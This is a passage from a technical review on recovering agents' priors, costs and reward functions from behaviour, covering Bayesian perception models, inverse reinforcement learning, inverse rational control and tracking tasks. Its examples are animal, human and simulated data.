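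Acerbi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated experiment in which a person reproduces time intervals and researchers try to infer the person's prior over durations. The basic design had 500 trials with short intervals (494 to 847 milliseconds) and 500 with long ones. The prior recovered from it was too narrow, because the researchers couldn't use the data to distinguish noise in perceiving an interval from noise in the movement that reproduced it. They then ranked four designs by how accurately each recovered the prior for short intervals. Measuring the movement noise separately had a 79% probability of being the best design. Using short intervals for all 1,000 trials had a 13% probability, the basic design 6%, and a design with feedback that encouraged people to report the single most probable duration 2%. In a simulated speed-perception task, the researchers recovered the prior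 fairly reliably, so the severity of the problem depends on the task.

*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed controlled experiments that varied the evidence people saw. In two of these, a total of 336 students saw balls drawn at random from one of two bingo cages and had to say which one. The experimenters told them the odds that each cage had been chosen, the mix of balls in each and the number of draws, and varied all three. Bayes' rule was the best single model of the choices, but a significant share of people put too much weight on either the sample or the initial odds. If the odds had never changed, the experimenters could not have distinguished the weight someone gave them from a preference for one of the cages.

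### When an observer can recover a model of perception

The most general positive result concerns tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as the angle of a tilted bar. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, prove that an observer can usually recover a person's prior, sensory precision and loss function from their estimates, without assuming a particular mathematical form for the first two. They model the person's internal measurement as

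m = F(s) + noise

where s is the true angle, the noise has standard deviation σ, and F describes how the senses encode angles. Where F is steep, the person can distinguish similar angles well. The Fisher information, J(s) = F′(s)² / σ², measures this precision. The loss is |ŝ − s|ᵏ, so k = 2 is the familiar squared error, and a larger k penalises big errors more heavily.

Finding the precision is the easy part. If people give clearly different answers to two slightly different angles, their perception must be precise there, and this holds whatever the loss. For squared error and small noise, the average error then reveals the prior:

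Bias(s) = (1/J(s)) × d/ds ln P(s) + d/ds (1/J(s))

The first term shifts estimates towards angles the person expects, and the second shifts them away from angles the person perceives precisely. Once the observer knows J and the bias, the only unknown is the slope of the log prior, which determines the prior.

When the observer doesn't know the loss, a single level of sensory noise leaves the prior and the loss confounded. A person with prior P₁ and exponent k₁ behaves like a person with exponent k₂ whose prior is

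P₂(s) ∝ P₁(s) × J(s)^((k₂ − k₁)/4)

People perceive vertical and horizontal bars more precisely than diagonal ones. Suppose the Fisher information is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. Someone who expects all angles equally and minimises squared error then gives the same answers as someone who expects vertical bars to be eight times as common as diagonal ones and minimises the eighth power of the error. An observer who assumed the first person was minimising the eighth power would wrongly infer that they strongly expect vertical bars.

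Two levels of noise are usually enough to tell the two people apart. An experimenter can create them by showing the bar for different lengths of time or at different contrasts, without knowing how much the noise changed. In the formula above, the bias grows in proportion to the noise variance for both people, so their biases differ only in smaller terms that the formula leaves out. This fits the finding that very different noise levels help most. In simulations, even 40,000 trials at one noise level were not always enough to identify the exponent, and going from one level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials.

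The proof requires the stimulus to vary along one dimension, the prior and the encoding to be smooth, and the noise to be small. The encoding must also keep the same shape at every noise level, although simulations suggest that this condition could be relaxed. The proof still holds if people occasionally guess or their movements contain symmetric noise.

There are also exceptions. They are rare in the sense that a prior and an encoding chosen independently at random would practically never form one, but a standard model of how people judge durations is among them. It combines Weber's law, under which noise grows in proportion to the duration, with a lognormal prior, a bell curve over the logarithm of the duration.

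Comparing two losses shows why this case fails. After a measurement, the person's belief about the logarithm of the duration is a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. The best estimate is exp(μ + v/2) for squared error and exp(μ) for absolute error. Lowering the prior's mean on the logarithmic scale by half the prior's variance lowers μ by exactly v/2 at every noise level. For example, if both priors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale, someone who minimises absolute error with a prior centred on 700 milliseconds gives the same answers as someone who minimises squared error with a prior centred on 669. Varying the noise therefore can't distinguish them. Hahn and colleagues propose first accustoming people to a mixture of durations with two peaks, so that their prior is no longer lognormal. This worked in a simulation, and an experiment could test it.

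Their analysis of existing data supports these predictions. In one dataset, people reproduced the angle of a striped pattern shown for between 20 milliseconds and one second. The recovered precision had the same shape for all five exposure times, and it agreed with measurements from a different kind of task. With 2,000 trials at a single exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5, but the difference could exceed 20 when the same number of trials was split between two very different exposure times. A large exponent, such as 8, fitted the full set of 9,936 trials better than the squared error that many studies assume. The recovered prior was nearly flat, as it should be if people had learned that the experiment showed all angles equally often. In a second dataset, on time intervals, every exponent fitted equally well.

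These results do not contradict the complete class theorem, because Hahn and colleagues' proof allows only one unknown number in the loss. It excludes people who mind an error more at some angles than at others, the kind of difference that produced the tie between the rats with unequal losses. Hahn and colleagues also assume that people are Bayesian, and say their theory doesn't cover models with discrete or high-dimensional hidden states. The T-maze model has eight discrete states, so the theory gives no guarantee for it or for most active inference models of the same kind.

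### Does the recovered prior change when it should?

If an observer has correctly separated a person's prior from their sensory encoding, changing what the person has learned to expect should change only the prior. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*. People tend to overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, for instance when judging what share of a set of dots is black. Tong and colleagues recovered an encoding that is most precise near 0 and 1. When they showed people proportions clustered around two values, the recovered prior developed two peaks, while the encoding kept its shape.

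Tong and colleagues assumed squared error. By the formula above, a different exponent would have changed the recovered priors, so their exact shapes are uncertain. But if the encoding stayed the same, a wrong exponent would multiply the priors before and after the change by the same function, leaving their ratio unchanged. The evidence that people's expectations changed is therefore stronger than the evidence about what they initially expected.

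### Separating beliefs from the costs of acting

The costs a person assigns to errors and effort can affect their actions in the same way as their beliefs. If someone keeps throwing a bean bag short of its target, they may think the target is nearer than it is, mind overshooting more than undershooting, or dislike the effort. For most cost functions, no formula gives the best action, so a fitting program would have to compute it again for every set of parameters it tried. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training a neural network to give the best action for any combination of beliefs, costs and noise. Training took ten minutes, after which they could draw 20,000 samples of the parameters for a 60-trial dataset in about ten seconds.

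The first simulation modelled people who had a prior over distances and unequal penalties for overshooting and undershooting. Across 100 datasets, fixing either the prior or the penalties at their true values made the estimate of the other more accurate than when both were unknown.

In real experiments, neither the prior mean nor the effort cost is usually known, so the researchers also varied the perceptual noise. They simulated a person with an effort cost over 45 trials with clear targets and 45 with targets that were harder to see. The method recovered both values well, whereas 90 trials at either noise level alone left the two estimates more uncertain and more strongly correlated. This is because a prior has more influence when perception is poor, while an effort cost of this form shortens every throw by the same proportion.

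This is consistent with the work of Hahn and colleagues, because Straub and colleagues assumed squared error and asked only how large the added effort cost was. The simulated people had a lognormal prior and obeyed Weber's law, and Hahn and colleagues show that varying the noise would not have identified the exponent under those conditions. An experiment can therefore answer one question about a person's costs but not another.

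Existing data from people gave mixed results. For one person, who slid a virtual puck towards a target, the data didn't distinguish between seven cost functions. For another, who had to produce forces of a given strength, the estimated prior mean varied greatly with the assumed cost function. The best-fitting cost function combined absolute error with a cost of effort. A researcher who had assumed squared error could have reported a quite different belief.

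### Letting a person's choices generate the next trial

Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to ask two kinds of question. *PriorProbe* (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026) did this to find out which emotions people expect to see in faces. On some trials, a participant saw a face and chose which of two emotions it showed. On others, the participant saw the name of an emotion and chose which of two faces expressed it better. Each choice helped determine the next trial. If a participant chooses each option in proportion to its probability, the sequence of faces and emotions eventually becomes a sample from that person's joint distribution, after a correction for how the computer proposes the options. The frequency of each emotion in the sample gives the prior, and the faces that go with each emotion give the likelihood.

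Fifty-five people completed 1,000 trials each, then classified 65 new faces that were especially ambiguous to a neural network. The network alone predicted 23.9% of their answers, compared with 14.3% for guessing among seven emotions. Combining it with each person's recovered prior raised this to 37.1%, and predictions improved for 49 of the 55 people.

This shows that the method captured something stable about individuals, but not necessarily a belief. Someone who tends to answer "sad" when in doubt would produce the same pattern as someone who expects more sad faces. The method also depends on people matching probabilities. If they favour the more probable option more strongly than matching implies, the recovered prior will be too extreme. For example, if two emotions are equally variable and the true prior is 60% to 40%, people who choose in proportion to the squared probabilities would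 appear to have a prior of about 69% to 31%.

### Equivalent rewards

The same ambiguity appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to find an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell proved in 2000 that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy, as Starace and Soule (2026) recount in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a fixed amount to the reward at every step of a task that never ends. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is compatible with anything the agent does.

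A less obvious change attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and pays the agent for moving to states with higher numbers:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + dΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and d is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. When we add up the discounted rewards of a task that never ends, all the extra terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This term is the same for every policy, so an agent behaves exactly the same with the new rewards as with the old ones, even though it appears to value different things. The softmax rule does not remove this ambiguity, because the differences in value between actions stay the same.

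Starace and Soule's own experiment doesn't measure how much harder beliefs are to infer than preferences. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters with one of four goals, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Their classifiers identified the goal at least 98% of the time, but the outlook only 34% of the time. When other language models played the characters, accuracy on the outlooks fell to between 11% and 22% (guessing would give 11%). However, these outlooks, such as "lawful good", are closer to values than to beliefs about hidden states. The classifiers also read text describing the situations as well as the actions.

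### Preferences of an agent that plans badly

So far the observer has known, or assumed, how the agent turns beliefs and preferences into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They show that behaviour can't be divided uniquely into a reward function and a planning algorithm, which is their term for the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour.

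Three explanations fit the behaviour of the trusting rat, which follows the cue 83.2% of the time. It may trust the cue, want the reward and usually choose the better arm. It may instead want to avoid the reward, but plan so badly that it usually chooses the arm it likes less. Or, if we allow for mistaken beliefs, it may want to avoid the reward and think the cue is wrong 90% of the time. All three give the same probability of following the cue, 0.832 for a single cue and 0.876 for two cues that agree, and no number of further cues would separate them. If the cue is usually right, long experience should rule out the mistaken belief, provided the rat learns from it.

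Mindermann and Armstrong argue that even a reasonable preference for simplicity can't distinguish the true division of behaviour into a reward and a planning algorithm from others that would be disastrous to act on. For instance, reversing both the reward and the planning algorithm makes the description only slightly longer and leaves the behaviour unchanged. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, such as "hungry rats want food", which observation alone can't supply.

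Critics object that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and could in principle do so in absurd ways, yet preferring simplicity appears to work well for them. A possible answer is that the simplest way to predict a person may not involve a planning algorithm and a reward at all, in which case there is no particular reason to believe the simplest such pair. The choice of explanation also matters in practice, because someone who wants to help the rat has to know whether it wants the food, while someone who only wants to predict it can use any of the three explanations.

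## How are models recovered from long, continuous behaviour?

To recover a model from long, continuous behaviour, an observer has to track the agent's hidden beliefs and work out how an agent with each candidate model would plan. An agent with two moves in the T-maze has ten policies to compare. With four actions to choose from at each of 20 moves, there are about a trillion possible sequences, and the agent may change its plans after each observation.

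*Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) uses the example of walking over rough ground. Walkers look about 1.5 seconds ahead and choose paths that are flatter over roughly the next five steps. They update what they know about the ground with each glance, and their view changes as they step. To model where a walker looks, a researcher needs to know how uncertain the walker is about the terrain and about placing their feet, and how much the walker minds effort and the risk of tripping.

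A POMDP can represent all of this, but the observer has to solve it again for each set of parameters they try. The likelihood of an action depends on its long-term value under those parameters, and finding that value means solving the POMDP. According to the 2019 version of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, this approach is feasible only for small problems.

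### Inverse rational control in a foraging task

Inverse rational control assumes that an agent chooses the best actions according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. Wu and colleagues demonstrated it on the two-box foraging task mentioned in the first section. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random, and the colour of the box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. The agent can wait, travel between the boxes or press a button to open one. The method has four steps:

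1. Write the task as a POMDP with unknown parameters θ. These include how often the agent thinks food appears and disappears, how informative it thinks the colours are, and how much it minds travelling and pressing the button.
2. Solve the POMDP for the current θ. This gives the long-term value Q(b, a) of every action a under every belief b.
3. Reconstruct the agent's beliefs from what it observed and did, assuming that it updates them using θ.
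4. Adjust θ to make the recorded actions more probable, and return to step 2.

The values in step 2 satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + d × E[ max Q(b′, a′) ]

R(b, a) is the reward the agent expects immediately, d is the discount factor, and b′ is the agent's next belief. The maximum is over the agent's next action a′, and E averages over what it might observe. A softmax rule then turns the values into probabilities. Without this rule, the probabilities would jump between 0 and 1, and the program would have no gradient to follow in step 4.

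Step 3 is easiest to see if we ignore the colours. After opening a box and taking any food, the agent knows that the box is empty. If it thinks food appears with probability g and disappears with probability h at each time step, its belief b that the box contains food then changes as follows:

b′ = (1 − h)b + g(1 − b)

In the first box, the true values are g = 0.15 and h = 0.05, but Wu and colleagues' simulated agent assumes 0.2 and 0.1. Five steps after emptying the box, it puts the chance of food at 55%, but the true chance is 50%. From the ninth step on, its estimate is too low, and it levels off at 67% instead of 75%. These mistakes affect when the agent goes back to the box, so an observer can infer them from its timing.

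Wu and colleagues divided each belief into a limited number of levels and let it drift slightly at random, so the observer can estimate only how probable each belief is. Their program uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the beliefs from the current θ and improving θ given those beliefs. Like other searches, it can stop at a local peak instead of the best θ.

They tested the method on one simulated agent over 5,000 time steps. The estimated parameters were close to the true ones, and the estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's real beliefs. A second agent built from the estimates chose each action about as often as the first and waited about as long between button presses. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) repeats the test with simulated neural recordings as well as behaviour.

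This version assumes that the observer sees everything the agent sees, so it leaves out noise in an animal's own senses. It also becomes impractical as the task grows. With ten levels of belief per box, two boxes give 100 combinations, and five boxes give 100,000.

### Training one ensemble for all the candidates

Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues addressed both problems in the 2020 version of the continuous method. In their virtual-reality task, a target called a firefly blinks briefly and disappears. The agent steers towards the remembered position and gets a reward if it stops close enough. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground, called optic flow.

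Before examining behaviour, the researchers train two neural networks by reinforcement learning. The actor takes a belief and a set of parameters θ and returns an action. The critic estimates the long-term value of that action, which helps train the actor. Each practice episode uses a new θ, so the networks learn to act well under the whole range of candidate models. Fitting then needs no further planning, and the program can directly calculate how the likelihood changes with each parameter.

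The agent's belief is a bell curve over its position and speed, which an extended Kalman filter updates at each step. (A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a noisy measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.) The experimenter knows the agent's true position but not its noisy impression of the optic flow. The 2019 version filled in the single most probable observation at each step, which amounts to assuming that the noise was always zero. Kwon and colleagues instead draw 50 possible sequences of observations, work out the beliefs that each would have produced, and maximise the sum over all time steps and sequences of

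ln P(oₜ | sₜ, θ) + ln P(aₜ | bₜ, θ)

The first term measures how plausible the imagined observation o is, given the true state s. The second measures how well the resulting belief b explains the action a.

A mistaken model produces characteristic errors in this task. Suppose one push of the joystick moves the agent 1 metre, but the agent thinks each push moves it 0.8 metres. If it ignores the optic flow, it will push five times to reach a firefly 4 metres away and stop 1 metre past it. An agent that dislikes effort tends to stop short instead.

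The method recovered parameters close to the true ones from 500 simulated trajectories of about 5 to 15 time points each. Animals repeat such tasks hundreds of times, so an experiment could supply this much data. Kwon and colleagues did not compare the method with others because they knew of none that solved the same problem. As in the earlier recovery studies, the simulated agents belonged to the family of models being fitted, and the 2019 version warns that a real animal may not belong to it.

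### Results from animals and people

In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) applied the method to a monkey doing the firefly task with a joystick. According to the conference abstract, the fitted model captured the monkey's behaviour. When the controls behaved unexpectedly, the monkey changed how much weight it gave to what it saw. It also valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The abstract gives no figures for the fit, so it is hard to judge how much better this explanation is than others.

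*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues) compared 14 autistic people with 25 neurotypical people on a version of the same task. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. The fitted models suggested that they underestimated how fast they were turning, which would make them turn too far, and that they minded the effort of moving the joystick less, which would explain the faster acceleration.

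For any one parameter, though, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. The groups separated better when the researchers used a linear classifier to combine the parameters, with the most weight on the assumed turning speed. With at least eight parameters for 39 people, a classifier can separate the groups to some extent by chance. The paper doesn't report how well the classifier would work on new people.

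In *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, Alefantis, Li and colleagues studied a monkey foraging at three boxes. Their program needs only a simulator of the task, not explicit equations for updating beliefs. It draws many possible states from the current belief, runs each one forward in the simulator and gives more weight to those that fit the next observation. The researchers assumed that the monkey had learned the correct model of the task, so their analysis could not reveal mistaken beliefs like those of Wu and colleagues' agent.

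They then fitted the monkey's choices directly as a function of its beliefs, allowing it to switch between three strategies. This avoids planning but does not show what the monkey wants. The fit suggested that the monkey's strategy changed over time, whereas inverse rational control as described above fits one set of parameters to the whole record. They had not yet tested whether three was the right number of strategies.

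*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also allows an animal's motives to change. It describes the behaviour of mice, both in a maze and moving freely, as a combination of recurring patterns. The method can infer the changing rewards behind these patterns only when the task has a finite number of states, because the calculation needs the long-term value of each state. For freely moving mice, it recovers the patterns but not the rewards.

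### Tracking a moving target

In some tasks, the planning problem has an exact solution. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, Straub and Rothkopf (2022) studied one such task, in which people follow a randomly moving target with a computer mouse. Psychologists use this task to measure how precisely people see, because it is much quicker than collecting hundreds of yes-or-no judgements. But the usual analysis had given much larger estimates of perceptual uncertainty than those judgements did.

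If movements add up linearly, penalties are squared distances and all noise follows a bell curve, the task is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control problem. In the best solution, a Kalman filter estimates where the target is, and a separate controller moves the cursor by a fixed multiple of the estimated gap between them. Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each containing the previous one as a special case.

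| Model | What it assumes about the person | New parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | The cursor shows their best estimate of the target's position | Perceptual uncertainty about the target |
| Optimal actor | They want only to stay on the target, but move imprecisely | Motor noise, uncertainty about the cursor |
| Bounded actor | They also dislike large movements | Action cost |
| Subjective actor | They may also be wrong about how the target moves | Assumed randomness of the target's position and velocity |

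A one-dimensional example shows why the Kalman filter model overestimates perceptual uncertainty. Suppose one person sees the target perfectly but minds a squared unit of movement as much as a squared unit of error. Their best strategy is to close 62% of the gap at each step. Another person moves without effort, but their perceptual uncertainty is as large as the target's typical step. This person also closes 62% of the gap on average, because each new observation is too noisy to trust fully. The Kalman filter model has no action cost, so when it is fitted to the first person, their lag is attributed to perceptual uncertainty.

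The two people still differ in that the second person's cursor also shakes with the errors in what they see. Mistaken assumptions affect the movement differently. Someone who thinks the target has a velocity, when it is moving at random, will tend to overshoot. As in the contrast task, the observer has to average over the person's noisy impressions, and an LQG problem also has an exact formula for this average.

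In simulations with 200 sets of parameters, two minutes of tracking gave a 95% range for perceptual uncertainty that averaged 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. Straub and Rothkopf cite simulations of a conventional experiment in which 800 judgements, taking about 20 minutes, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.6 times. When the simulated people had action costs, the two models without such costs overestimated perceptual uncertainty, and model comparison always favoured the model that had produced the data.

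The researchers then reanalysed data from three people who had done both the tracking task and the conventional one with the same blurred spots. At the five higher contrasts, the Kalman filter model's estimates of perceptual uncertainty were on average 3.46 times those from the conventional task, and the subjective actor's were 2.39 times. At the lowest contrast, the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40. The subjective actor also reproduced the timing of people's movements better, and had by far the best score on a measure of how well each model should predict new data. According to this model, two of the three people wrongly assumed that the target had a velocity.

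In a second dataset, three people followed a target with a finger. The subjective actor was the best model for two of them, and the bounded actor was best for the third. The subjective actor was also the best model in a third dataset, in which a person, two monkeys and a marmoset followed a visual pattern with their eyes.

This is good evidence that a model of tracking needs to include the cost of acting. But the estimate is still more than twice the conventional one, so something may be missing from the model, or the two tasks may not measure quite the same thing. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that at low contrast people may give up following a target they can still see, or may combine what they see over a longer time. The evidence for false beliefs about velocity is weaker, because a hand with momentum would also overshoot, and none of the four models includes momentum.

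### When the task is not linear

The LQG solution does not apply to an arm with two joints, for example, because the hand's position is not a linear function of the joint angles. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* handles such cases by approximating the system with a linear one around the path the agent took. The observer needs only this path, not the agent's muscle commands. At each step, the program represents what the agent might believe as a bell curve, uses it to predict the agent's next position, and updates it using the position the agent reached.

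The researchers simulated agents with 100 sets of parameters in each of four tasks, with 50 trajectories per set. They compared their method with one that ignores the agent's uncertainty about what it perceives. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true parameter.

| Task | New method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Navigating to a target | 31% | 199% |
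| Controlling a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

In a further simulation, an agent had to reach a target in the dark but could see its own position better near a light. It first moved away from the target towards the light, only to find out where it was, and then turned back. The new method recovered this explanation, while the comparison method inferred that the agent liked that side of the room. An observer could make the same mistake about the rat in the T-maze by concluding that it goes to the cue because it likes the lower arm.

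Economists use rational inattention models to study agents that choose how closely to look when information is costly. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer can recover an agent's rewards and information cost together from its choices in these models.

The nonlinear method represents a belief as a single bell curve, which cannot describe a rat's belief that the reward is on the left or the right but certainly not in between. The researchers expect the method to give inaccurate results for such beliefs and to have difficulty with large numbers of parameters. They used only simulated data.

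### Learning a driver's model from recordings

In all the methods so far except the 2025 study of mice, the researchers decided in advance what the hidden states stood for. In *World Model Learning From Demonstrations With Active Inference* (2023), Wei, Garcia and colleagues had a program define the states from drone recordings of cars following other cars on highways, in the public INTERACTION dataset. Their active inference agent had 30 hidden states and 60 actions with no predefined meaning. The program learned how the states change, what the driver observes in each one, which states the driver prefers and how the actions translate into acceleration and steering.

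To keep planning manageable, the agent assumes that it will know the state exactly from the next time step on. The program alternates between solving this simplified planning problem and adjusting the model to make the recorded driving more probable.

The researchers compared several versions of the active inference agent with behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy the drivers' actions. On recordings not used for training, the agents predicted acceleration with an average error of 0.11 to 0.14 m/s². The network's error was 0.08 m/s² with one set of input features and 0.135 m/s² with another, so it was not consistently more accurate.

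The researchers also let the trained agents drive in a simulator, where the car in front repeated its recorded movements. Over 15 scenarios, the agents finished an average of 13 metres from the real driver's final position and never hit the car in front. Their average distance from the centre of the lane was 1.37 metres, but in some runs they drifted up to 15 metres away and did not correct their course. Agents that steered by a point 30 metres ahead and the car in front stayed in the lane much better than agents that used distances to the lane boundaries, although both kinds had predicted recorded driving about equally well.

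The learned model helps to explain the drifting. In the version that planned with expected free energy, the model had hardly any way back from undesirable states to desirable ones, so an agent that had left its lane expected little benefit from steering back. Real drivers presumably know that they can return to their lane, but they rarely leave it, so the recordings contain few examples of returning. The likelihood of the behaviour depends little on parts of a model that the behaviour never uses.

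The result also depended on how the researchers assumed drivers plan. When they replaced expected free energy with a simpler objective based only on preferences, the program learned a model in which it was much easier to move between states. Both versions fitted the same drivers. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to the method Da Costa and colleagues wanted for learning an active inference agent's whole model from complex behaviour. It produced an agent that usually drives like a person, but its model is not a believable account of what drivers think.

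### Networks trained on simulations

For some models, calculating even an approximate likelihood takes too much computation. *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a task in which people see three coloured arrows, each pointing left or right. One colour is correct, and it changes without warning. A participant chooses a colour to follow and presses the corresponding key, but the experimenter sees only the key. What the participant learns depends on which colour they chose, so an exact likelihood may have to consider up to 3⁷²⁰ sequences of colours in a session of 720 trials.

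Simulating a participant is easy, however, and the simulation records the colour as well as the key. Pan and colleagues' method, LaseNet, uses this to train a neural network in three steps:

1. Simulate up to 9,000 participants with different parameters, saving both their visible behaviour and their hidden variables.
2. Train the network to work out the hidden variables from the behaviour.
3. Give the network the behaviour of real people or animals.

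The network reads each session forwards and backwards, so it can use later choices to infer what someone was thinking earlier. Training takes at most 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the trained network can analyse any number of participants without a new search. Pan and colleagues tested it on five models, three of which had no tractable likelihood. They report that its estimates were close to the true values in simulations and competitive with those of standard methods. They also applied it to data from mice.

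Kwon and colleagues' ensemble is also trained in advance, but it replaces only the planning and still calculates a likelihood. LaseNet maps behaviour directly to hidden variables, so its estimates depend on the simulations it was trained on. The range of simulated parameters acts like a prior, and the network can only estimate the variables of the simulated model. If researchers train it on simulated reward learners, it will output a changing expectation of reward even for a mouse that goes left out of habit. It doesn't calculate the model evidence either, so researchers need another way to check whether they simulated the right model.

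## Why do hand-written models fail on complex behaviour?

Researchers can usually write an agent's model by hand when they designed the task. Whoever builds a T-maze decides where the reward can be, what the cue means and which moves the rat can make, and so knows the hidden states before the rat does anything. Schwartenbeck and Friston say that the same kinds of matrices can describe nearly every laboratory task. They also warn that hidden states are harder to define than matrices, which hardly matters in a T-maze but matters a great deal when modelling a commuter, because nobody has a list of the states a commuter distinguishes.

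Da Costa and colleagues likewise recommend hand-written models only for simple tasks. Such models fail on complex behaviour in a real environment for several separate reasons.

### Too many structures and plans

The structure of a model consists of its variables and the direct influences between them. Researchers often draw it as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows connect the variables and never form a loop. The number of such graphs on n variables is

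N(n) = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × C(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × N(n−k), with N(0) = 1

Here k runs from 1 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. Two variables allow three graphs (no arrow, or an arrow in either direction), three allow 25, and five allow 29,281. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. A computer scoring a billion graphs per second would need about 132 years to score them all, and fitting a single graph to behaviour can take minutes.

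Background knowledge greatly reduces the number of possible graphs, but still leaves far too many to write down. If the researcher knows the order in which the ten variables arise, each of the 45 pairs either has an arrow or does not, which leaves 2⁴⁵ graphs, or about 35 trillion. This count also assumes that the researcher has already chosen the right ten variables.

The number of possible plans also grows rapidly with their length. An agent with four actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten steps. In a T-maze the modeller can list the policies, but a larger task needs a rule for which plans the agent considers. If the agent plans two stages of five steps separately, it has only 2 × 4⁵, or 2,048, sequences to compare. Da Costa and colleagues expect stacked models to reduce the work in this way, and doubt that just scaling up a model is the right way to reproduce sophisticated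 behaviour. But the observer then has to guess where the agent divides the task, and a wrong guess can make the predictions wrong even if the beliefs and preferences are right.

### What the agent notices and learns

An observer also doesn't know which features of a situation the agent attends to. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used language models to classify the reasons people gave for choosing between gambles. In 95% of cases, the reasons implied the choice the person had made. The reasons varied mainly with the structure of the problem and less from person to person, which is hard to explain with a model in which the same features always matter. People may look for reasons after choosing, so this match doesn't prove that the reasons caused the choices.

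Sometimes the feature that mattered isn't in the record. A doctor may withhold a drug because the patient looks confused, but the hospital's database contains only blood pressure and test results. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that near-optimal decisions can then look poor, and that the inferred rewards may be misleading. Their method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

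Agents also learn while the observer is watching. In the earlier cue example, the observer could follow the rat's changing trust because the rat's learning rule was known. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer with weaker assumptions about how the agent learns. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can find this learner's best action simply by predicting whatever it did last. But no method can recover the full reward function of every such learner. Someone who tries several kinds of film and settles on thrillers shows that they like thrillers best, but may never show whether they prefer comedies to westerns.

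An observer can recover the full rewards, up to a constant, if the learner follows a softmax rule and its estimates approach the true values, because it then keeps choosing the less attractive options at rates that reflect their value. The observer therefore needs an assumption about the learner's choice rule to identify more than its favourite option.

A wrong assumption about how an agent learns may do only temporary damage. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates an agent that chooses among four options 2,000 times, and an observer that misjudges how uncertain the agent was about one of them at the start. The observer's errors were largest early and generally shrank as the agent gained experience. This is less reassuring for an agent that keeps meeting new things. Da Costa and colleagues describe simulated agents with spare hidden states. An agent that has only seen birds can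 start using a spare state when it sees a cat, so a list of hidden states that was right at the start of the record would be wrong by the end.

### When every candidate is wrong

Model comparison always selects a model, even if every candidate is false. With enough data, it selects the one whose predictions come closest to the agent's behaviour. That model's parameters take whatever values bring its predictions closest, whether or not those values describe anything about the agent.

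Suppose a rat trusts the cue completely and follows it whenever it looks, but on a third of trials it doesn't look and picks an arm at random. It then follows the cue on 2/3 + 1/6 of trials, or about 83%. An observer whose candidate models all assume that the rat looks every time, and who uses the earlier softmax rule with c = 1, will conclude that the rat thinks the cue is right about 90% of the time. If the rat follows the cue on 167 of 200 trials, the evidence favours this conclusion over the model in which the rat ignores the cue by about 10²¹ to 1. More data would make the observer more certain of the wrong answer. Doubling the reward reveals the mistake, because the fitted model predicts that the rat will follow the cue 96% of the time, but it stays at 83%.

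An observer can't tell from the fitted parameters alone that a hand-written model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the agent doesn't follow the assumed decision rule, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

The decision-noise parameter is especially likely to absorb errors, because any pattern the model leaves out looks like randomness. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this had misled psychologists about the horizon task. In the standard model of that task, people choose more randomly when they have more choices ahead of them. The study pooled about 1.27 million trials from 1,392 participants and trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the choices. The networks typically gave the choice a person made a probability of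 62% to 65%, compared with 58% for the standard model, so the standard model had treated some predictable behaviour as noise.

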